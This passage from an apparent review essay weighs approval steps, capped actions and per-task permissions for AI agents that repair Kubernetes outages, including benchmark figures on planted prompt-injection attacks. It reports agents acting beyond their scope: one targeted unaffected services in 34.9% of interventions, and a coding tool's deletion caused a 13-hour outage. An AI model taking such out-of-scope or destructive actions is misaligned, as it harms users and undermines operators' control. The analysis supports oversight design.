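Every ARBITER run required approval, but a script gave it immediately, so the 80 seconds don't include the time a person would take to respond. The test itself replaced the faulty image with the good one after 240 seconds, so an engineer who took more than about 160 seconds to respond would have approved a repair that was no longer needed.

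A language model did the planning in only one of the live tests, the overloaded node. Claude Sonnet chose the right service in all five runs, but latency was 4.39 seconds, worse than with the autoscaler, which the developers attribute to the model's response time. On ten recorded cases of faulty images, three Claude models chose the same action as the rules every time. They did better than the rules on a case the researchers had made up, in which a neighbour starved a pod, by choosing to move the pod, whereas the rules would have given it more processor time. The models chose this only after the researchers had added a missing description of the eviction action to the prompt, and the researchers had written the decisive evidence into the case by hand.

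The validator rejected all eleven bad proposals in the safety test, including proposals to delete a namespace or run 99 replicas, and one with broken JSON. It also rejected one of 78 ordinary model outputs, a request for three replicas. The bad proposals the paper describes are all unknown, oversized or malformed, so a program can reject them without analyzing the incident. A well-formed request to roll back a healthy service would have been a harder test. ARBITER's automatic undo wouldn't necessarily help with such a request either, because it covers only changes to replicas and processor time. It also reacts only when pods stop being ready, so a change that leaves them ready but slower stays in place.

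### Task success under restriction

Progent compares the same agents with and without its restrictions on two benchmarks. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, and ASB is a similar benchmark with ten scenarios. With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without the restrictions and 1.0% with them. In ASB, the restrictions reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The paper presents task success in charts and describes it as maintained on AgentDojo and comparable on ASB. Task success fell marginally with some other models. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools regardless of their arguments, reduced task success more and stopped fewer attacks.

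This is the best evidence that narrow permissions don't have to make an agent much less useful. But neither benchmark contains a cluster. The permissions an office task needs are usually clear from the request. Somebody who asks for a summary of their email doesn't need the agent to send money. With an alert, the agent may know only that checkout is slow. The right repair may be a restart, a rollback or a change to a database that nobody has mentioned, so a policy written at the start has to be based on much less information.

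None of the operations benchmarks that Tian, Zhao and their colleagues describe seems to run the same agent under different permissions, which would show how permissions affect its usefulness. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on live Kubernetes applications, with about 60 overlapping faults per run, but gave them all the same 19 tools and policy checks. The paper compares its benchmark with others, including ITBench and SREGym, which differ in their faults, their telemetry and whether agents can change a live cluster. Their tasks also differ, so comparing scores across them wouldn't isolate the effect of permissions.

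The results are still relevant because these agents had fairly wide permissions. They could restart, scale and roll back services, edit configuration, and patch the source code and deploy the result. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and the one that reached 2.4% was a fixed table of rules with no language model. So broad permissions alone didn't produce many repairs. But the test was much harsher than an ordinary night, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and about six were active at a time. With five faults in a run, one agent handled 16.7% of them from detection to repair. The two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also aren't the strongest available.

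Tian and colleagues measured how much user traffic suffered errors or delays, with an agent and with no intervention. In seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, users were worse off with the agent, by up to 50.5%. None of the agents tried a forbidden operation such as deleting the namespace, but one aimed 34.9% of its interventions at services unaffected by the incident it was working on. A permission limited to checkout would stop that kind of mistake.

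In one run, a restriction slowed the agent down. A service had a bad image tag, and Claude Code correctly identified the service. It tried two configuration changes that didn't help, and then a patch that the policy layer refused. When it chose the rollback, two minutes remained before the benchmark removed the fault, and the repair didn't take effect in time. A refusal message that listed the permitted repairs might have saved some time.

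The strongest production evidence that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, a system that predicts failures and takes a small set of preventive actions, without a language model. Its developers measured outcomes over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of that evidence to how little Narya may do. This seems right, because people can measure what each action achieved when there are only a few well-defined ones. Zhao and colleagues also cite Flow-of-Action, a diagnostic agent that follows written procedures and located 64% of faults, against 35.5% for an agent free to investigate as it liked. The procedures limit the agent's method rather than its permissions, but the result suggests that more freedom doesn't always make an agent more useful.

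### What each restriction costs

The table marks each entry as measured (M), calculated from stated figures (C) or argued (A).

| Control | Task lost | Delay added | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each call | Repairs nobody answers in time (A) | However long the engineer takes (A) | Wrong or hijacked requests, if the engineer reads them (A) |
| Git review | Urgent repairs (A) | Usually longer than an approval (A) | Lasting mistakes in configuration (A) |
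| Notification afterwards | None (A) | None (A) | Repeats of a bad action (A) |
| Four phases | Every repair before the third phase (A) | At least 34 days for 100 capped restarts (C) | Early mistakes by an untested agent (A) |
| ARBITER's four capped actions | Repairs not on the list; no figure | About 80 seconds to repair a bad release, with no person involved (M) | 11 of 11 invalid proposals (M) |
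| Progent's policy for each task | Little or none, on office tasks (M) | No figure | Attacks down from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% (M) |
| Removing customers' text from logs, as Pasquini and colleagues did | 17 of 36 runs succeeded instead of 18 (M) | No figure | Every attack in the test (M) |
| Permission for one service only | Faults whose cause is elsewhere (A) | None (A) | Out-of-scope actions, up to 34.9% of one agent's interventions (frequency M, prevention A) |

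The measured entries are mostly about attacks, and they come from tests in which no real person approved anything. Nearly all the entries about repairs lost to the restrictions are arguments rather than measurements, although these entries matter most to the engineers who would work under the restrictions.

### Fast repair at night

The case for giving an agent wide permissions is strongest during an overnight outage. In InfoQ's scenario of 300 simultaneous alerts, an engineer spends three hours moving between six dashboards before finding the cause. An agent that could investigate and repair the problem without waiting for anyone would spare the company most of that outage. The builders say that in their last phase, the agent runs the night shift.

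But the cause in that scenario is a changed firewall rule, which the repairs they name for their agent, restarting a pod and clearing a cache, would not fix. The agent would instead save engineers the time spent searching for the cause. Its longest investigations take 15 minutes, so if it found the cause in that time and an engineer needed ten more to wake up and approve the repair, the decision would come after 25 minutes instead of three hours. Full autonomy would save only those last ten minutes and would require letting the agent edit firewall rules.

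The case for narrow permissions is that a wrong repair prolongs the outage. A restart empties caches and destroys evidence of what went wrong. A rollback can be worse, because the old release may not be able to read a database whose structure the new release has already changed.

These two arguments can go into one inequality. Let *d* be the delay that approval adds, *q* the share of proposed repairs that are wrong, *k* the share of wrong repairs that the engineer catches, and *W* the extra time that a wrong repair costs. Approval shortens the average outage if

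*q* × *k* × *W* > *d*

Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, the engineer catches 80% of them, and approval takes ten minutes. Approval then stops a wrong action in 4% of cases, so it saves time on average only if a failure would lose more than 10 ÷ 0.04 = 250 minutes. An unnecessary restart of checkout wastes perhaps ten minutes, so the agent can do it without approval. The deletion by Amazon's coding tool caused a 13-hour outage, or 780 minutes, which is well above the threshold. If engineers approve by habit, they catch almost no errors, and approval adds ten minutes to every repair while preventing almost no failures.

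The formula counts only minutes of outage, so it leaves out stolen data and lost evidence. A company also has to estimate *q* and *k* from its own records. For checkout, the formula supports an arrangement between the two positions. The agent restarts the service without asking, up to three times a day, and sends a notification. It prepares the rollback and pages an engineer, who checks whether the release touched the database before approving. If the engineer doesn't answer, the request should go to a second person. It shouldn't be approved automatically when the time runs out, because an attacker can choose an hour when everyone is asleep.
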